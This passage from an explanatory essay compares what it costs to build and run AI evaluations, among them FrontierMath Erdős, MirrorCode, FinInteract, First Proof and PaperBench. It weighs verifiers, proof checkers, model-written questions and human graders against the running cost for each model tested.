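Verifiers can be faulty too. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers would not reliably recognise a correct solution. It later removed another because it was no longer confident that any solution was small enough for the verifier to check. Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. If the true share is a quarter, each solvable problem costs a third more than the average package. An audit can't easily find the unsolvable ones, because a model's failure on them looks the same as a failure on a very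 hard problem.

This format also excludes most research mathematics, which asks for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check. The collection leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch doesn't report percentage scores, and it retires each problem once someone solves it, so the collection can't rank models that have solved nothing. Epoch also has to judge who deserves credit for a solution. In September 2026, it added a "human + AI" label after several people had found solutions by closely directing a model.

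### Erdős problems at $300 an attempt

A later Epoch set, FrontierMath Erdős, needs no custom verifiers. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a catalogue of them. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, and Epoch split those 65 into 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a standard program checks the proof.

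*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) argues that this covers far more of mathematics than verifiers do, because it works for any conjecture that Lean can express. A false conjecture is still a fair task, since the model can disprove it. Contributors to a Google DeepMind project had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures into Lean. Epoch had AI translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. There is no reference answer to get wrong, but a translation could still misstate the conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and were seeking further review.

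Epoch hasn't published what the set cost to build, but the set required no per-problem fee like Tier 4's. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, so running one model on all 68 costs up to $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models Epoch tested solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. The computing for all of Astra's attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures it solved. Testing this one model therefore cost more than half as much as the hypothetical $375,000 in Tier 4 fees. The other four models could have added as much as $82,000 if they used their whole allowance.

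Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of Astra's official run at roughly $20,000, but it was probably higher. Epoch's software calculated costs at about half the model's eventual price, so the failed attempts that reached the spending limit had each used $545 to $572. At the eventual price, the run cost about $37,000. Epoch corrected the score by excluding a conjecture that Astra had disproved for $405.

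The official scores are weak evidence of which model is better. If two equally good models solve two conjectures between them, one model will solve both about half the time. The extra attempts are more convincing because Astra solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. A commissioner that wants this evidence has to pay for the repeated attempts.

The scores also mix mathematical ability with skill in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to rebuild a result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a proof and still reach its spending limit before it finished translating the proof into Lean.

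A test built from open problems also shrinks as they are solved. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch can compare those models only on the conjectures that remained open. Hundreds of other Erdős problems are open and could be used without a writing fee, but Bloom had already picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult.

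### Rebuilding existing software

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a finished program as its answer key. A model has to rebuild the program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation, run the original any number of times and observe the output (Epoch AI, *MirrorCode*).

The new program succeeds only if it produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. According to Epoch AI, the model never sees about a third of them, so it can't pass by storing a list of expected outputs.

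The original program serves as the reference solution, so nobody has to write one. Difficulty rises with the size of the program, from small utilities to interpreters with tens of thousands of lines of code. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski suggested that the method could extend to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Choosing a bigger program doesn't require scarcer experts, so the price of a question need not rise in the way Esposito and Zhang assume. Adding programs still takes a lot of engineering.

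Running the test gets expensive instead. Coding tests often limit a model to between $1 and $10 per task, but one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 for a single run, which lasted 19 days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $50 an hour, that would cost $4,000 to $34,000, which Epoch avoided paying because it didn't need a person to do the task first. (The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch treats that as near-perfect, although it falls short of the set's own standard.)

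For its public ranking, Epoch tests each model three times on each of 15 programs in two programming languages, for a total of 90 runs. If every run cost as much as the gotree run, testing one model would cost about $22,600.

When MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the top score, 56%, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model still failed the most complex tasks. The best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). So scores still had room to rise, but they were already rising quickly.

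A MirrorCode score applies to software with an exact specification. Much of a programmer's job is working out what a customer wants, but in this test the original program defines what is required. Only the output counts, so the test doesn't reward code that is easy to maintain. Models have probably seen much of the original code in training, because the programs are open source. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results entirely, because models succeeded on some programs that had passed a screen for memorisation and failed on some that they seemed to remember. Epoch keeps three of the 25 programs private.

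### Questions written by a model

The cheapest approach is to have an AI model write the questions. For *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write 173 questions about company accounts, each with two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its apps business. The tested model has to ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions to find out which figure they mean.

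GPT-5 drafted each question from a company filing and wrote a hidden note that specified what the question meant. Automatic rules rejected malformed drafts. GPT-5 and a smaller version of it then made a total of ten attempts to answer each question without the note. A question was rejected if two or more attempts found the intended answer.

The accepted questions cost 31 cents each in model usage fees, or about $54 for the set. Only 11.3% of the candidate passages produced an accepted question. A yield that low would multiply the cost about ninefold with human writers, but here a rejected passage usually cost two cents.

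The 31 cents excludes human spot checks on 10% to 20% of the accepted questions and the computing needed to collect the filings. If each spot check took 15 minutes at $50 an hour, the checks would add an average of $1.25 to $2.50 per accepted question, or four to eight times the model fees. Two annotators with finance qualifications also reviewed questions for the paper, so even this estimate may be low.

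GPT-5 can write questions that it usually can't answer, because it writes them using a note that is hidden when it has to answer. It answered 20.2% correctly when it had to ask for the missing information and 95.4% when it was given the note. Newer models also had difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, scored 44% on a sample of 50 questions. A model can therefore write a hard test for models as strong as itself, or stronger, if it has information they lack. Similarly, someone can create a hard factoring problem just by multiplying two large primes.

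But the questions are hard because information is missing, not because the finance is difficult. GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models scored 93% to 95% when given the note, so the set would already be close to saturated as a test of accounting knowledge. People who could ask only one question scored 30%, which suggests that a low score partly reflects the difficulty of guessing an arbitrary intention. The answers come from official filings. If GPT-5 had to work out the answer to a difficult question itself, that answer would be no more reliable than GPT-5, and a commissioner would again need an expert to check it.

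The filter also makes GPT-5 look worse than its rivals, because it removes questions that GPT-5 can answer without the note. With no search and no chance to ask, GPT-5 scored 0.6%, while models from six other companies averaged 10%. Wang and colleagues suggest using other companies' models to filter part of the set.

### Paying people to grade

Proofs, reports and designs often have no single correct form. A commissioner can pay experts to judge the model's work after it has finished, but must pay again for every new model.

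First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, took its problems from the contributors' own research. The contributors had already solved them but not published the proofs, so the answers were by-products of work that somebody else had funded. Grading the second round still took thirty referees, with two or three for each of the 39 submissions from four AI systems. Seven of the 10 problems had at least one passing submission.

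That makes 78 to 117 referee reports. If each took four hours at $50 an hour, the grading would have cost $15,600 to $23,400, or about $3,900 to $5,900 per system. The referees also considered novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, none of which a proof checker can assess. But referees can disagree, and a new panel may be stricter than the last.

Workplace tests can cost far more to grade. Based on Wan and colleagues' wage estimate for GDPval, reviewing every task once would cost roughly $113,000 for each new model.

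Burnham recommends using judges who are already at work. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, two judges mark each solution using detailed instructions. Google entered its model's solutions anonymously, so the judges marked them like everyone else's. Google got a credible result without recruiting a panel or commissioning problems. But the contest takes place only once a year and covers one kind of mathematics.

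Burnham also proposes entering AI-written stories in fiction competitions, and Adamczewski proposes asking academic reviewers to spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on AI-written papers, perhaps with developers paying them. But Burnham notes that some academic fields are already short of referees, and too many AI entries could overwhelm a small competition.

AI judges are much cheaper. Grading PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $66 per paper with a small OpenAI model. Burnham is unsure how far to trust AI judges to assess quality, but he thinks they could plausibly work when experts have written a very detailed rubric. The commissioner then has to pay experts for the rubric, which is itself a kind of reference answer.

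### The bill for each new model

Running costs matter more as the number of tested models grows. If a set costs *F* to build and *R* to run on one model, testing *M* models costs

F + MR.

Take the hypothetical $375,000 in fees for Tier 4. At the assumed price of $20 per million tokens, running its 48 private problems costs up to $960. FrontierMath Erdős costs up to $20,400 per model. Even if it had cost nothing to build, Tier 4 would be cheaper overall after about 19 models. If Epoch spent $100,000 on building the Erdős set, Tier 4 would be cheaper after about 14. (The two sets don't measure the same thing, and Tier 4 is now saturated, so the comparison concerns only the bill.)

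| Test | What decides whether an answer is right | Cost of testing one model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Reference answers | Up to $960 | 48 problems, a million tokens each |
| Open Problems | Verifiers | Up to $4,000 | 50 problems, four attempts each, a million tokens per attempt |
| First Proof | Referees | $3,900–5,900, grading only | Four hours per report at $50 an hour |
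| PaperBench | An AI judge | About $9,500 | Published estimate |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A proof checker | Up to $20,400 | 68 conjectures at $300 |
| MirrorCode | The original program | About $22,600 | 90 runs at $251 |

All of these figures are calculations except the one for PaperBench, which comes from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The article also reports that testing nine models on nine sets for one public ranking of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) cost about $40,000. Running these tests eight times to see how consistent the agents are would cost about $320,000. Eight full runs of the Erdős set would cost up to $163,000 per model.

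Sets of short questions are also much easier to shrink than tests of agents. Hugging Face cites research in which evaluators cut the computing for one large collection by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, the best reduction was only 2 to 3.5 times, because each task is long and its result varies from run to run.

Waiting also saves money. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At the slowest rate, a $20,400 run would cost about $2,300 after one year. But by then, many more people could afford to use the ability the test was supposed to reveal. Cottier thought that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

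### Where known answers are still needed

Most of the tests with automatic checking cover mathematics and software. A program can check a polynomial or compare two outputs, but it can't determine whether an account of a medieval land dispute is right. For history, anatomy or law, a commissioner has to either use questions with known answers or pay people to grade each response. A commissioner that wants to cover dozens of such fields and test every new model can usually afford only questions with known answers.

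Developers also test unfinished models many times during training. Researchers saved 2,464 versions of Pythia, a family of small models, to study how abilities develop. Running the Erdős set on all of them would cost up to $50 million, and nearly every score would be zero. Asking each version a hundred short questions, at an assumed cent per question, would cost about $2,500 in total and might show when an ability first appeared. Burnham accepts that expensive tests make it harder to test a small company's new model on the day it comes out, but someone choosing a cheap model for everyday work needs that quick comparison.

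Known answers also make failure easier to interpret. If a model fails a question that a specialist has solved correctly, it lacks something the specialist has. But a model may fail an open problem because the problem is centuries beyond anyone's reach or because the required solution doesn't exist.
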